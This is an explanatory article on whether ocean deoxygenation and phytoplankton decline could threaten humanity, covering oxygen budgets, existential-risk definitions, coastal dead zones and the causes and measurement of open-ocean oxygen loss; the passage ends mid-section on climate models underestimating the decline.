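# Ocean Deoxygenation and Phytoplankton Decline as Possible Existential Threats

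## Oxygen in the air and the sea, and what counts as an existential threat

Ocean deoxygenation is the decline in the total oxygen dissolved in the world's seawater. The ocean has lost more than two per cent of its oxygen since the middle of the twentieth century, according to *Ocean oxygen* (Grégoire, Oschlies and colleagues, 2023), a review for the European Marine Board. The main causes are global warming and nutrient runoff from farmland. Some measurements also show a decline in phytoplankton, the microscopic drifting organisms that carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis and feed most marine life. A common worry is that, if the sea makes half of the world's oxygen, these two trends could one day leave people with nothing to breathe. Other worries concern poisonous gas, food and the climate. Judging any of them requires knowing where oxygen comes from and how much of it the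 air and the water hold, and deciding how bad a disaster must be to count as existential.

### Where oxygen comes from

Plants, algae and some bacteria build organic matter, the carbon compounds of which living things consist, out of carbon dioxide and water. Sunlight supplies the energy and oxygen is the by-product:

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for organic matter in general. Respiration is the reverse reaction. It combines organic matter with oxygen, releasing energy, carbon dioxide and water. Animals respire the food they eat, and microbes respire the dead leaves and algae they decompose. Primary production is the making of organic matter. Gross production is the total, and net production is what remains after the producers respire part of it for their own upkeep.

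Since the two reactions mirror each other, organic matter that decays completely uses up as much oxygen as was released in making it. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, call the cycle of life a "do-nothing loop" as far as oxygen is concerned. Photosynthesis on land releases around 5 petamoles of oxygen a year, and photosynthesis at sea releases about as much again (a petamole is 10¹⁵ moles, the chemist's unit for counting molecules). But land organisms use up nearly all of the land's share within months to years, and marine organisms do the same at sea. NOAA, the United States ocean and weather agency, states that the ocean produces at least half of Earth's oxygen, but that marine life consumes roughly the same amount.

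Some dead matter sinks to the seabed, where sediment buries it before microbes have finished breaking it down. The oxygen that its decay would have used stays in the water and eventually reaches the air. This process is called organic carbon burial. Gattuso, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *Humans will always have oxygen to breathe*, put the share of primary production that escapes decay at roughly 0.1 per cent. Grégoire and colleagues estimate that over the last 12,000 years burial in ocean sediment has released about 0.016 petamoles of oxygen a year, and burial in peat on land about 0.003. The burial of pyrite, an iron sulphide that forms in marine mud, adds a further 0.005, which brings the total to about 0.024 petamoles a year. At that rate, it would take about one and a half million years to supply the oxygen now in the atmosphere. In reality it would take longer, because old rocks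 and volcanic gases continually remove oxygen by reacting with it.

The popular saying that every second breath comes from the ocean is right about oxygen production but misleading about the oxygen we breathe. Grégoire and colleagues prefer six breaths in seven, because marine burial of organic carbon accounts for about 86 per cent of the oxygen released by burial over the last 12,000 years. Their figure applies that recent ratio to a far longer history, and they acknowledge that the rates were not constant. Either way, the oxygen in the air is mostly very old. Its amount depends on how much organic carbon stays out of contact with the air, and hardly at all on how much oxygen phytoplankton produced this year.

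### Two unequal stores

The atmosphere holds about 37,125 petamoles of oxygen, according to Keeling and colleagues. Grégoire and colleagues estimate that the sea holds 1/132 as much, and the UN Atlas of the Oceans gives 1/158, or about 280 and 235 petamoles respectively. By either estimate, the sea holds less than 1 per cent of the free oxygen in the air and sea combined.

A loss of oxygen that is large for the ocean is therefore tiny for the atmosphere. Warming water releases oxygen into the air, but even if the air had to replace two per cent of the ocean's store, about 5 petamoles, the atmosphere would lose only a little over 0.01 per cent of its oxygen. The human body depends on the partial pressure of oxygen, the part of the total air pressure that oxygen contributes, which also falls with altitude. Keeling and colleagues equate a drop of 1.3 millimetres of mercury, from a sea-level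 value of 159, with a climb of 70 metres. On the same scale, replacing the ocean's loss would be equivalent to a climb of about one metre. Gattuso and colleagues think that people could go on breathing for millennia even if photosynthesis itself stopped.

Fish are much more vulnerable to oxygen shortages than animals that breathe air, partly because they have far less oxygen to draw on. Oxygen makes up about a fifth of the volume of air but well under 1 per cent of the volume of seawater. Winds also mix the whole atmosphere in under a year, so local shortages outdoors hardly ever arise. The ocean takes about a thousand times as long to mix, so a patch of water can run short of oxygen and stay short while the water above it has plenty.

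Oceanographers measure dissolved oxygen, the oxygen gas in the water, in micromoles per kilogram. The ocean-wide average is between 170 and 200. Water is hypoxic when it has too little dissolved oxygen for many animals, and the conventional cut-off is near 60, or about two milligrams of oxygen per kilogram of water. According to the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate, reprinted in Designing Buildings' *Hypoxic*, there is no universal threshold, and the figure of 60 does not translate directly into biological effects. Some species suffer at levels well above 60, though others live below it.

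A two per cent loss of oxygen can be serious because the loss is uneven and some water was already close to the cut-off. The average loss is only 3 or 4 micromoles per kilogram, which a fish in well-supplied water would not notice. Which water is most at risk depends on how oxygen enters and moves through the sea. Oxygen enters near the surface, from the air and from phytoplankton, which need light and so live no deeper than about 200 metres. Below that depth nothing makes much oxygen, but animals and microbes use it up as they feed on what sinks from above. The deep ocean depends on ventilation, the sinking and mixing that carry oxygen-rich surface water downwards. Most of this happens near the poles, where the water is cold and can hold more gas. Stratification hinders ventilation. Warm or fresh water is light and lies on top of cold, salty, dense water, and the sharper the difference in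 density, the harder it is for wind and currents to mix the layers.

Oxygen minimum zones form where ventilation is weak and a lot of organic matter sinks. They are naturally oxygen-poor layers at middle depths in the open ocean, and are strongest along the eastern edges of the tropical oceans, such as off Peru and Namibia. A dead zone is a coastal area whose bottom water turns hypoxic, usually because nutrient pollution has fed a heavy growth of algae, which then sink and rot. Water in either kind of zone may lose practically all its oxygen, a state called anoxia. Some microbes can then respire with sulphate, which is abundant in seawater, and release hydrogen sulphide, a gas that is poisonous to animals and people. Anoxia with hydrogen sulphide in the water is called euxinia. Geologists use the term oceanic anoxic events for past episodes in which anoxia spread across large ocean basins,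 typically for 100,000 to 1,000,000 years.

### Three scales of harm

Philosophers who study the end of civilisation use "existential" more narrowly than politicians and newspapers do. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), counts a risk as existential if it threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. He sorts harms by scope, from personal through local and global to "pan-generational" (affecting all or almost all future generations), and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk has to be both pan-generational and crushing. He classes the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable, and genocide as local and crushing, so neither is existential.

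Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and names three ways it could happen: humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse everywhere and never recover, or the world could become permanently locked into some terrible form of society. He excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be". The bar is therefore so high that a famine that killed half of humanity would not meet it if the survivors rebuilt over several centuries.

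A disaster of that size is usually called a global catastrophe, a term with looser boundaries. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, suggest that it means the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They concede that the number is partly arbitrary. They also think the usual definition of existential risk is a poor basis for science, because it depends on an unsettled view of what humanity's future ought to contain. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several rival definitions and finds no decisive arguments between most of them. The dispute matters less for the ocean, because the feared outcomes are mass death and the breakdown of societies, which all sides would recognise as catastrophic, and hardly anyone expects low-oxygen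 water to cause a more disputed outcome such as a stable tyranny.

Applied to a process in the sea, the three scales come to this:

| Scale | Reach | Severity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional harm | One coast, basin or fishery and the people who live from it | Lost catches, income and health, and possibly deaths | A season to many decades, while trade, aid and migration from outside can soften the effect |
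| Global catastrophe | People on every inhabited continent, including those far inland | Deaths on the order of a quarter of humanity, with food or other critical systems badly disrupted | Years or decades, too fast for societies to adapt, but with recovery still possible |
| Existential threat | Everyone, or so many that no surviving region could rebuild | Extinction, or the loss of civilisation | Permanent, outlasting every attempt at recovery |

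Whether ocean deoxygenation is an existential threat depends partly on how long it harms people, which may differ from how long the water stays changed. Grégoire and colleagues expect the deep ocean to keep losing oxygen for centuries after greenhouse gas emissions stop. That is close to permanent on a human scale, but it doesn't show how severe the harm to people would be. The sea could stay altered for a hundred thousand years while people on land lived tolerably well.

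A slow process can still be an existential threat. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's remark on climate change that the disaster may lie far off, while what we do now could "all but lock in" its arrival. Ord therefore dates the catastrophe from the point of no return. On this view, an ocean process that took several thousand years would qualify if nobody could stop it once it had started and its final effects were devastating. The first condition is hard to judge, because people would have several thousand years to find a remedy, and no one has a good way of estimating what they will be able to do by then.

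The ocean could also contribute to a disaster that it could not cause alone. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that is dormant under one set of conditions and becomes active under another. Poor fisheries might be manageable for a world with working farms and ports but much more serious for the survivors of a nuclear war.

### How a change in the sea could reach people everywhere

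Most people do not depend directly on the sea, so ocean damage would cause harm beyond the regional scale only if its effects spread inland. The most direct route is through the air. The atmosphere mixes so quickly that a real shortage of oxygen would reach every country at nearly the same time, but it holds so much oxygen that removing enough to affect breathing would be difficult.

Hydrogen sulphide forms in anoxic water, usually well below the surface. To threaten people, it would have to rise through the surface layer, where oxygen normally destroys it, and then spread over land in harmful concentrations before the wind diluted it. These conditions are much easier to meet near a euxinic coast than in the middle of a continent.

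The ocean could provide less food if fish habitat shrinks or if phytoplankton, the base of the food web, decline. Grégoire and colleagues write that a billion people depend on what the ocean provides, and island communities on coral reefs are among the most exposed. The loss would become a global catastrophe only if its effects spread beyond those who eat or sell fish, through prices, migration or conflict, and if it came faster than farms and fish ponds could replace the food.

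Climate is the slowest of the four routes and the hardest to trace. Phytoplankton take up carbon dioxide, and part of that carbon sinks into the deep sea when they die, so a less productive ocean may leave more carbon dioxide in the air. Low-oxygen water also favours microbes that make the greenhouse gases nitrous oxide and methane. The harm would occur on land, as heat and failed harvests, in places with no connection to the sea. Because warmer water holds less oxygen and mixes less readily, any resulting warming would cause further deoxygenation.

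## How fertiliser creates dead zones on coasts

Fertiliser can strip the oxygen from a stretch of coastal water within a few months, whereas warming takes decades to lower oxygen noticeably in the open ocean. Scientists have mapped the two largest coastal dead zones, in the Baltic Sea and the Gulf of Mexico, for decades. Their records show what limits the spread of low-oxygen water and how easily the sea recovers when pollution falls, which helps in judging whether oxygen loss could ever harm people far from the coast.

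### From the field to the seabed

Crops take up only part of the nitrogen and phosphorus that farmers apply. Rain carries some of the rest into rivers, and sewage and manure add more. Most of the nitrogen travels as nitrate, which dissolves easily. How much reaches rivers depends on how fast fields drain as well as how much fertiliser they receive. Perforated pipes, called tiles, lie under much of the American Midwest and carry water to streams before soil microbes can convert its nitrate into nitrogen gas. *2025 Forecast* (Turner and Rabalais, 2025) cites an Iowa watershed where tiles delivered 15 to 43 per cent of the stream's water but up to 80 per cent of its nitrogen.

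When the nutrients reach sunlit water at the coast, phytoplankton multiply into a bloom. The nutrient in shortest supply limits the bloom's size, and off Louisiana that is usually nitrogen. Zooplankton, which are small drifting animals, eat many of the cells and excrete the remains in fast-sinking pellets. Dead cells also clump together and sink. Because the water is shallow, most of this material reaches the bottom layer before it decays.

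Bacteria then break down the dead algae and use up oxygen, so a little fertiliser can lead to a large loss of oxygen. *Ocean deoxygenation, the global phosphorus cycle* (Watson, Lenton and Mills, 2017) uses a ratio of 150 oxygen molecules for every atom of phosphorus in the decaying matter. Phytoplankton contain about 16 atoms of nitrogen for each atom of phosphorus. A tonne of nitrogen that ends up in algae can therefore remove about 21 tonnes of oxygen from the water, roughly the amount in 3 million cubic metres of warm, well-aerated seawater. The actual loss may be higher, because algae can reuse the nitrogen that decay releases, or lower, because some of the decay happens near the surface, where the air replaces the oxygen.

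Bottom water runs short of oxygen only if stratification cuts it off from the air. Off Louisiana, the river's fresh water floats on the salty water of the Gulf, and the summer sun strengthens the layering by warming the surface. *Report from 2025 Shelf-wide Hypoxia Cruise* (2025), by Louisiana State University and the Louisiana Universities Marine Consortium, found that the surface was 7°C warmer than the bottom and much less salty. It would probably have taken a big storm to mix the two layers. Many of the sampled sites had almost no oxygen left in the bottom water and were close to the point at which hydrogen sulphide forms.

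### The Gulf of Mexico

Ships have surveyed the dead zone off Louisiana and Texas in most summers since 1985, mapping where the water just above the seabed is hypoxic, with no more than two milligrams of oxygen per litre. Models and sediment cores suggest the area had no significant hypoxia before the 1970s. Turner and Rabalais link its appearance to farming, and note that fertiliser use rose from 1.5 million tonnes of nitrogen a year in 1960 to 8.1 million in 2014.

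Between 1985 and 2024 the zone covered an average of 14,133 square kilometres in late July, a little under 1 per cent of the Gulf. The smallest area was 40 square kilometres and the largest was 22,720, in 2017. The 2025 survey found 11,401. For 2026, NOAA (2026) forecast about 18,200, but the survey found only 3,449, the second smallest area on record. Tropical Storm Bertha had crossed the northern Gulf just before the survey and mixed oxygen down to the seabed. After an earlier windy summer, NOAA's *Summer ‘Dead Zone’ Smaller than Average in Gulf of Mexico* estimated that the zone needs one to two weeks of ordinary weather to regain its full size. The 2026 figure is therefore weak evidence that the pollution has eased.

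A task force of federal agencies, tribes and 12 states wants to bring the five-year average size of the Gulf of Mexico dead zone below 5,000 square kilometres by 2035. The average is now about 9,700, according to NOAA (2026). Without the stormy summer of 2026, the other four years average about 11,300, more than twice the target.

Official and academic accounts of the nutrient supply seem to conflict. The United States Environmental Protection Agency's *Task Force Reports Progress Toward Pollution Reduction Goals for Gulf of America* (2026) reports that total nitrogen has fallen 28 per cent from a baseline, well above the task force's 2025 target of 20 per cent. Phosphorus rose by 13 per cent, which the agency attributes partly to old phosphorus leaking from soils and riverbeds. But LSU's *2026 ‘Dead Zone’ Is Smaller than Average following Tropical Storm Bertha* (2026) finds no significant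 reduction in nitrate since 2001.

Both may be right. The agency's figure covers all forms of nitrogen and is adjusted for changes in river flow. Turner and Rabalais look at what reaches the sea. They find that the river contains slightly less nitrate per litre than it did 20 years ago but carries more water, so the total has stayed about the same. Algae respond to the nitrogen that arrives, so the unadjusted figure is the better guide to the dead zone.

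### The Baltic Sea

Low-oxygen water has spread in the Baltic even though nutrient inputs have fallen, partly because of the sea's geography. The Baltic is nearly landlocked. Rivers keep its surface layer fairly fresh, while heavier, saltier water enters from the North Sea over shallow sills in the Danish straits. The boundary between the layers lies 50 to 80 metres down and lasts all year, so winter storms do not resupply the deep water with oxygen as they do on an open shelf. Only rare, large inflows from the North Sea can do that, and the last series came between 2014 and 2016, as Liblik, Siht and colleagues (2025) write in *Recent stagnation period and unprecedented deoxygenation in the Baltic Sea*.

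Most of the excess nutrients entered the Baltic between the 1950s and the late 1980s, according to *Oxygen Survey in the Baltic Sea 2024* (Hansson and Viktorsson, 2024). In the central Baltic and the Gulfs of Finland and Riga, hypoxic water covered an average of 22 per cent of the seabed between 1960 and 1998, including 5 per cent covered by anoxic water. Between 1999 and 2023 the averages were 30 and 17 per cent, and the preliminary figures for 2024 are 34 and 18 per cent. The survey's cut-off for hypoxia, about 2.9 milligrams per litre, is higher than the American one, so the hypoxic figures would be somewhat smaller by the American standard, but the growth of the anoxic area does not depend on that cut-off.

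Phosphorus in the mud explains much of the delay. Where the bottom water contains oxygen, iron minerals in the sediment hold on to phosphate. Without oxygen, the minerals dissolve and the phosphate escapes into the water. Mixing carries some of it up to the light, where it feeds cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria. Many of them can take nitrogen from the air, so they bloom even when rivers bring less nitrate. The blooms sink and decay, which uses up more oxygen and frees more phosphate.

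Liblik and colleagues estimate that oxygen-free sediment releases about 60,000 tonnes of phosphorus a year. This is a rough figure, calculated by multiplying an average release of 1.2 tonnes per square kilometre by an anoxic area of 50,000 square kilometres. If algae took up all of that phosphorus once and then decayed in deep water, they would use about 9 million tonnes of oxygen, but only part of the phosphorus reaches sunlit water each year. Two other observations support the idea that the phosphorus comes from within the sea. Watson and colleagues cite measurements of how phosphate varies in the Baltic's low-oxygen water, which indicate that most of the phosphate comes from the sediment rather than from land. The Finnish Environment Institute reports that phosphorus kept rising in the Gulf of Finland after nutrient loads clearly decreased in the 2000s, and attributes the rise to water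 flowing in from the main basin.

Density and warming, as well as phosphorus, help keep the deep water short of oxygen. The inflows of 2014 to 2016 left the deep water so dense that later, weaker inflows could not displace it. Liblik and colleagues estimate that warming has sped up decay there by 12 to 17 per cent compared with the long-term average. In the Eastern Gotland Basin, one of the main deep basins, so much hydrogen sulphide and ammonium has built up that they would use up 2.5 million tonnes of incoming oxygen before any stayed dissolved, about twice as much as in 2013. Liblik and colleagues think improvement over the next decade is highly unlikely. Ingelfinger (2026) reports in *Baltic Sea still waiting for oxygen-rich water* that the large inflow some people hoped for in early 2026 did not arrive.

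The Baltic therefore shows that a dead zone can sustain itself for decades after the pollution that caused it has eased. But the Baltic's sills trap much of its phosphorus as well as keeping oxygen out. Off Louisiana, where sediment also releases phosphorus, currents replace the surface water every two to three months in summer, which makes it harder for the cycle to sustain itself. Watson and colleagues suggest that a similar feedback could operate across the whole ocean, though over thousands of years.

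### How much of the sea is affected

*Spreading Dead Zones and Consequences for Marine Ecosystems* (Diaz and Rosenberg, 2008) compiled published reports of hypoxia from more than 400 coastal systems, with a combined area of more than 245,000 square kilometres. *Declining oxygen in the global ocean and coastal waters* (Breitburg et al., 2018) put the number above 500, and fewer than a tenth of these were known to have had hypoxia before 1950.

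Such lists include a site only if someone has measured its oxygen and published the result. Part of the increase must therefore come from better monitoring, and many sites in poorer countries are probably missing. The number of sites is also a poor measure of the total area affected, because one site can be a small estuary or a large part of the Baltic.

The area is more informative. The ocean covers about 361 million square kilometres, so 245,000 square kilometres is about 0.07 per cent of it. Even if surveys had missed nine-tenths of the affected seabed, the share would stay below 1 per cent. The share by volume is far smaller, because low-oxygen water on a shelf usually forms a layer only metres or tens of metres thick. If the layer were 50 metres thick throughout these areas, much thicker than it is off Louisiana, it would make up about 0.001 per cent of the ocean's water.

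These shares understate the damage, because shallow coastal water is among the most productive in the sea and many people fish there. The northern Gulf of Mexico alone supplies between a quarter and a third of the United States' catch. Still, the harm is regional, since dead zones kill or displace animals on particular coasts and affect people elsewhere mainly through seafood prices.

### Recovery after the pollution falls

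The largest known recovery of a dead zone happened by accident, on the north-western shelf of the Black Sea. In the 1970s and 1980s, fertiliser from the Danube and other rivers created a dead zone there that covered up to 40,000 square kilometres in bad years. (The shelf is separate from the deep Black Sea, which naturally has no oxygen and contains hydrogen sulphide below about 100 metres.) When the communist economies collapsed around 1990, farmers lost their subsidies and used much less fertiliser. Diaz and Rosenberg report that the nutrient supply fell by a factor of two to four and that the dead zone had disappeared by 1995.

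Later work suggests a slower and less complete recovery. Capet, Beckers and Grégoire (2013) combined a computer model of the shelf with about 14,000 oxygen measurements and found hypoxia at the end of every summer from 1981 to 2009. They argue that earlier researchers overestimated the recovery because many measurements came from places and months in which hypoxia is rare. They also found that organic matter left in the sediment from the years of heavy pollution keeps using up oxygen, with a typical timescale of about nine years.

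Cleaning up sewage can work well because it comes from a few pipes rather than millions of fields. The tidal Thames in London had almost no fish in the 1950s, but they returned over the following decades as sewage treatment improved. The evidence from Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, is harder to interpret. Its 2026 dead zone was among the smallest and shortest-lived since 1985, according to *Chesapeake Bay’s 2026 dead zone among smallest on record* (2026), a press release from William & Mary, a Virginia university. Marjorie Friedrichs, a marine scientist at the university, credits low river flow, wind and cool spells, and thinks cuts in nutrient pollution probably helped too. Telling these causes apart would take several such years under varied weather.

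On the evidence so far, an open shelf that mixes every winter can improve substantially within about ten years of a large cut in nutrients. A deep, nearly closed basin such as the Baltic may take several decades or longer.

### Why dead zones stay near the coast, and what warming does to them

A dead zone needs nutrients from land, a surface layer of less dense water, and a seabed shallow enough for sinking algae to reach it before they decay. These conditions rarely occur together far from a river mouth. Off Louisiana, hypoxia extends no more than about 125 kilometres from shore and to depths of about 60 metres, and it is most common where the water is 20 to 30 metres deep. Further out, the river water mixes with the rest of the Gulf, which dilutes the nutrients, and sinking matter decays over a much greater depth. Turner and Rabalais expect that forecasters will eventually have to account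 for the limited space on the shelf. More fertiliser could create more dead zones and make existing ones last longer, but it would not easily extend them into the open ocean.

The seasons also limit dead zones. The Gulf zone appears in spring, is most severe in summer and breaks up in autumn, as cooling and storms mix the water. In the Baltic, permanent layering keeps the deep water low in oxygen all year, but land and sills confine it. The hydrogen sulphide there also lies mostly below 80 metres, under water that contains oxygen.

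Warming generally makes dead zones worse by lowering oxygen and strengthening stratification. Hypoxia in Chesapeake Bay now starts earlier in the year. In the central Baltic, the surface stayed below 6°C, cold enough for the upper layers to mix easily, for an average of 156 days a year before 2000 and 134 days a year between 2003 and 2022.

The Gulf may be an exception, at least by area. Some models predict that warming will enlarge its dead zone by 1 to 10 per cent, but Turner and Rabalais argue that warming has begun to reduce the area of dead zone produced by each tonne of nitrogen. They think warmer water favours smaller phytoplankton and zooplankton, whose cells and faecal pellets sink more slowly, so more of them decay before they reach the bottom. This would explain why forecasts for 2022 and 2023 were far too high, but the evidence is mainly a statistical fit to a few recent years.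 Area can also be misleading. In the hot summer of 2025 the zone was slightly smaller than average, but where hypoxia occurred it filled a third to a half of the water's depth.

Cutting fertiliser runoff can help a single coast a lot but the open ocean only a little. Grégoire and colleagues see net-zero greenhouse gas emissions as the way to stop oxygen loss in the open ocean's upper layers. The table compares the two problems.

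| | Coastal hypoxia | Ocean deoxygenation |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Nutrients from farms and sewage | Global warming |
| Place | Bottom water of shallow shelves, estuaries and nearly enclosed seas | The ocean as a whole, with naturally oxygen-poor layers most at risk |
| Duration | Weeks to months each year on open shelves, but decades in basins such as the Baltic | Decades so far, and centuries more in the deep ocean |
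| Remedy | Less nutrient runoff, with results in about ten years or, in closed basins, much later | Net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, with little effect on the deep ocean for centuries |

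## How warming removes oxygen from the open ocean, and how far it may go

Fertiliser depletes coastal water, but warming lowers oxygen in the ocean as a whole. Ignoring the mixing between neighbouring waters, the amount of oxygen left in water that has sunk below the sunlit layer is:

oxygen left = oxygen taken in at the surface − (yearly use × years since leaving the surface)

Warming can lower oxygen levels in the open ocean because warmer water absorbs less oxygen, stronger stratification keeps sunken water below the surface for longer, and faster respiration can use up more oxygen each year.

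### Warm water holds less gas

Surface water exchanges gas with the air so quickly that it stays close to saturation, the most oxygen it can hold at its temperature. A kilogram of seawater can hold about 330 micromoles of oxygen at 2°C, about the temperature of water that sinks near the poles, but about 225 at 20°C, roughly 30 per cent less. Between these temperatures, each degree of warming lowers the limit by nearly 6 micromoles on average, with the effect weakening from about 8 micromoles near 2°C to about 4 near 20°C.

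Oschlies (2021), in *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss*, simulated an ocean that warmed by an average of 0.16°C between pre-industrial times and 2020 and lost 1.8 per cent of its oxygen. Most of the ocean is cold, and cold water can hold about 8 micromoles per kilogram less oxygen for each degree of warming. The simulated ocean could therefore hold about 1.3 micromoles per kilogram less, which is a little over 0.6 per cent of the average concentration of 200. By this rough estimate, lower solubility explains about a third of the loss. Oschlies got a similar share, about 30 per cent, by adding to the model an imaginary oxygen that no living thing uses.

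Deep water does not touch the air, so it cannot release gas to it when it warms. Lower solubility reduces oxygen in the deep sea only as warmer surface water, carrying less oxygen, sinks and replaces older water. Seawater at 30°C, about as hot as the open ocean gets today, can still hold about 190 micromoles of oxygen per kilogram, more than three times the usual cut-off for hypoxia. No plausible warming could make the ocean anoxic through lower solubility alone.

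### Less oxygen reaches the depths

The thermocline, where temperature falls quickly with depth, extends from the bottom of the wind-stirred surface layer to about 1,000 metres. In the subtropics, the wind drives surface water down into it along sloping layers of equal density, and currents carry some of this water towards the equator. Oschlies, Brandt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Drivers and mechanisms of ocean deoxygenation* that warming makes these ventilated layers shallower and thinner, and may also weaken the mixing that carries oxygen down through them. The eastern tropical oceans receive little of this flow even without warming. These areas, called shadow zones, contain the large oxygen minimum zones of the Pacific and Atlantic.

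The deep ocean gets its oxygen from the overturning circulation, in which cold, salty water sinks in the North Atlantic and around Antarctica and spreads through the ocean basins over centuries. Warming and meltwater make the surface water lighter where it sinks, so less of it goes down. Around Antarctica, measurements over recent decades show that the bottom water has warmed and the overturning has weakened.

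A modest slowdown in ocean circulation can remove a lot of oxygen from deep water because it gives microbes more time to use the oxygen, which they do slowly but continuously. In Oschlies's 2021 simulation, which assumes that emissions ended in 2020, the deep water is several hundred years older by 2650 and typically holds about 30 micromoles less oxygen per kilogram. If the extra age is 300 years, the microbes use only about 0.1 micromoles per kilogram each year, too little to notice from one year to the next.

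Palter used a climate model to isolate the effect of altered currents when carbon dioxide doubles, and found that they may slow the loss of oxygen for some decades, even though the Atlantic part of the overturning circulation weakens. The pace of the loss depended mostly on mixing at scales too small for climate models to simulate directly. Modellers have to approximate this mixing, and their choice of approximation affects the projected pace.

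### Respiration speeds up, with a small effect on the total

Warmth speeds up metabolism, so animals and microbes need more oxygen. *The quiet crossing of ocean tipping points* (2021) lists this among the causes of ocean deoxygenation. But the total amount of oxygen that microbes can use depends on how much organic matter sinks to them, and faster decay does not add to that supply. More of the matter decays nearer the surface, where the air can replace the oxygen more easily, and less reaches microbes in the deep. According to the 2018 review, the ocean as a whole might gain a little oxygen this way.

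The same review estimates the size of several biological effects, all of them small. Changes in metabolism, in sinking matter or in the nutrient supply could each explain about a tenth of the loss in the tropical thermocline. Warming also helps microbes consume dissolved organic matter, which does not sink by itself. If the results of a study of coastal waters hold for the whole ocean, this could explain up to a tenth of the global loss. Even if all the organic carbon now buried in the seabed decayed instead, the extra oxygen demand would be only a fiftieth of the ocean's current annual oxygen loss.

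### The share of each cause

Schmidtko, Stramma and Visbeck (2017), in *Decline in global oceanic oxygen content during the past five decades*, calculated how much less oxygen seawater could hold as it warmed and compared this with the measured loss. Lower solubility explains about half of the loss in the top 1,000 metres, about a quarter in the top 2,000 metres, and about 15 per cent over the full depth, because it explains almost none of the loss in the deep ocean. Circulation and respiration must account for the rest, but this method cannot separate them.

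Solubility accounts for a larger share of oxygen loss in models than in measurements. Oschlies's figure is 30 per cent, and Li, Huang and Liu (2023), in *Air-sea O2 flux and its influence on ocean oxygen cycle*, put it at about 25 per cent, with circulation responsible for the other 75. According to the 2018 review, solubility removes about 13 teramoles of oxygen a year in both models and measurements (a teramole is a thousandth of a petamole). The measured loss from all causes is 96 teramoles a year. The total loss in models is less than half that, so the same 13 teramoles make up a larger share. The models probably underestimate the loss from causes other than solubility.

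Changes in ventilation are the most likely explanation for most of the remaining oxygen loss. In simulations, oxygen in the thermocline falls most where the water has spent longer away from the surface. The table combines the estimates.

| Cause | Top 1,000 metres | Below 1,000 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Lower solubility | About half of the measured loss | Almost nothing in measurements, and under a fifth in Oschlies's simulation |
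| Weaker ventilation | Probably most of the other half | Probably most of the loss, though natural swings in circulation also contribute and nobody has separated them out |
| More or faster respiration | Perhaps a tenth | Probably very little, because most organic matter decays before it sinks that far |

### What the measurements show

Ships have measured dissolved oxygen accurately since 1903, mostly by chemically analysing water samples. Schmidtko and colleagues gathered these records, mapped them by location and depth, and calculated the trend since 1960. They estimate that the ocean holds 227.4 petamoles of oxygen and that it lost 4.8 ± 2.1 petamoles in fifty years, or between 1.2 and 3.0 per cent. The lowest of the other estimates for the same period is a little over 1 per cent.

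Most of the loss, about 70 of the 96 teramoles a year, came from below 1,200 metres. The deep ocean also accounts for most of the uncertainty, because measurements there are scarce and the change in any one place is small. Estimates for the upper ocean also differ. According to the 2018 review, an early study found a loss of about 55 teramoles a year between the 1970s and the 1990s, while two later studies covering longer periods found about 25.

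The loss is also uneven. The tropical and North Pacific account for about 40 per cent of it and the Southern Ocean for about 16 per cent. The Arctic accounts for nearly 8 per cent, although it has less than 1.2 per cent of the ocean's volume. Slower overturning could explain the steep fall in the South Atlantic only if the circulation had stopped completely, which it has not. Schmidtko and colleagues therefore attribute most of the South Atlantic loss to natural variation over several decades. For that reason, the 2 per cent figure is better treated as the measured loss than as the loss caused by warming, though the overall pattern closely resembles model simulations of global warming.

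Since the mid-2000s, scientists have also deployed about 1,800 floats with oxygen sensors. The floats drift with the currents and measure the water as they rise from as deep as 2,000 metres. Their data still have large gaps, so Sharp and colleagues trained machine-learning programs on the float and ship data to estimate oxygen from temperature, salinity, depth, place and season. *Revealing hidden oxygen variability in the North Pacific* (Ishizu and Ogata, 2026) reports their estimate that the top 2,000 metres lost 0.79 ± 0.04 per cent of their oxygen per decade between 2004 and 2022.

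This is nearly twice the rate that Schmidtko and colleagues found, but they covered all depths over five decades, so the difference does not prove that the loss is accelerating. The error range also looks too small. The method assumes that oxygen has the same relation to temperature and salinity where nobody has measured it. Technicians also corrected about half of the float profiles by comparing them with maps of long-term average oxygen, which might hide part of a decline. Still, Ishizu and Ogata found that the reconstruction broadly agrees with ship surveys in the North Pacific, with both showing a decline across the basin and local increases.

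Schmidtko and colleagues estimate that oxygen minimum zones have also grown, and that the volume of anoxic water more than quadrupled between 1960 and 2010. Anoxic water still fills well under 1 per cent of the ocean, and its volume varies naturally from decade to decade as tropical winds change.

*Emerging Climate Signals in Tropical Oxygen Minimum Zones* (Delteil, Lévy and Bopp, 2026) compared 32 runs of one climate model to separate the effect of the climate from this natural variation. The runs differed only in their starting conditions, so any change they shared came from greenhouse gases and other outside influences. In the model, the outer edges of the tropical zones, where oxygen is below 120 micromoles per kilogram, expanded everywhere, and the change stood out from natural variation in the second half of the twentieth century. The innermost part of the Pacific zone, with less than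 20 micromoles, expanded north of the equator and shrank south of it. The date at which a change stood out varied by 20 to 30 years between runs, so a few decades of ocean measurements may not be enough to show whether a particular zone is growing because of warming.

### Why models lose less oxygen than the real ocean

Climate models consistently simulate a loss of oxygen from the ocean, but less than half of the measured decline. They do better near the surface, simulating about 70 per cent of the measured rate at a depth of 300 metres. They also fail to reproduce where in the thermocline the loss happens or how much oxygen varies from year to year.

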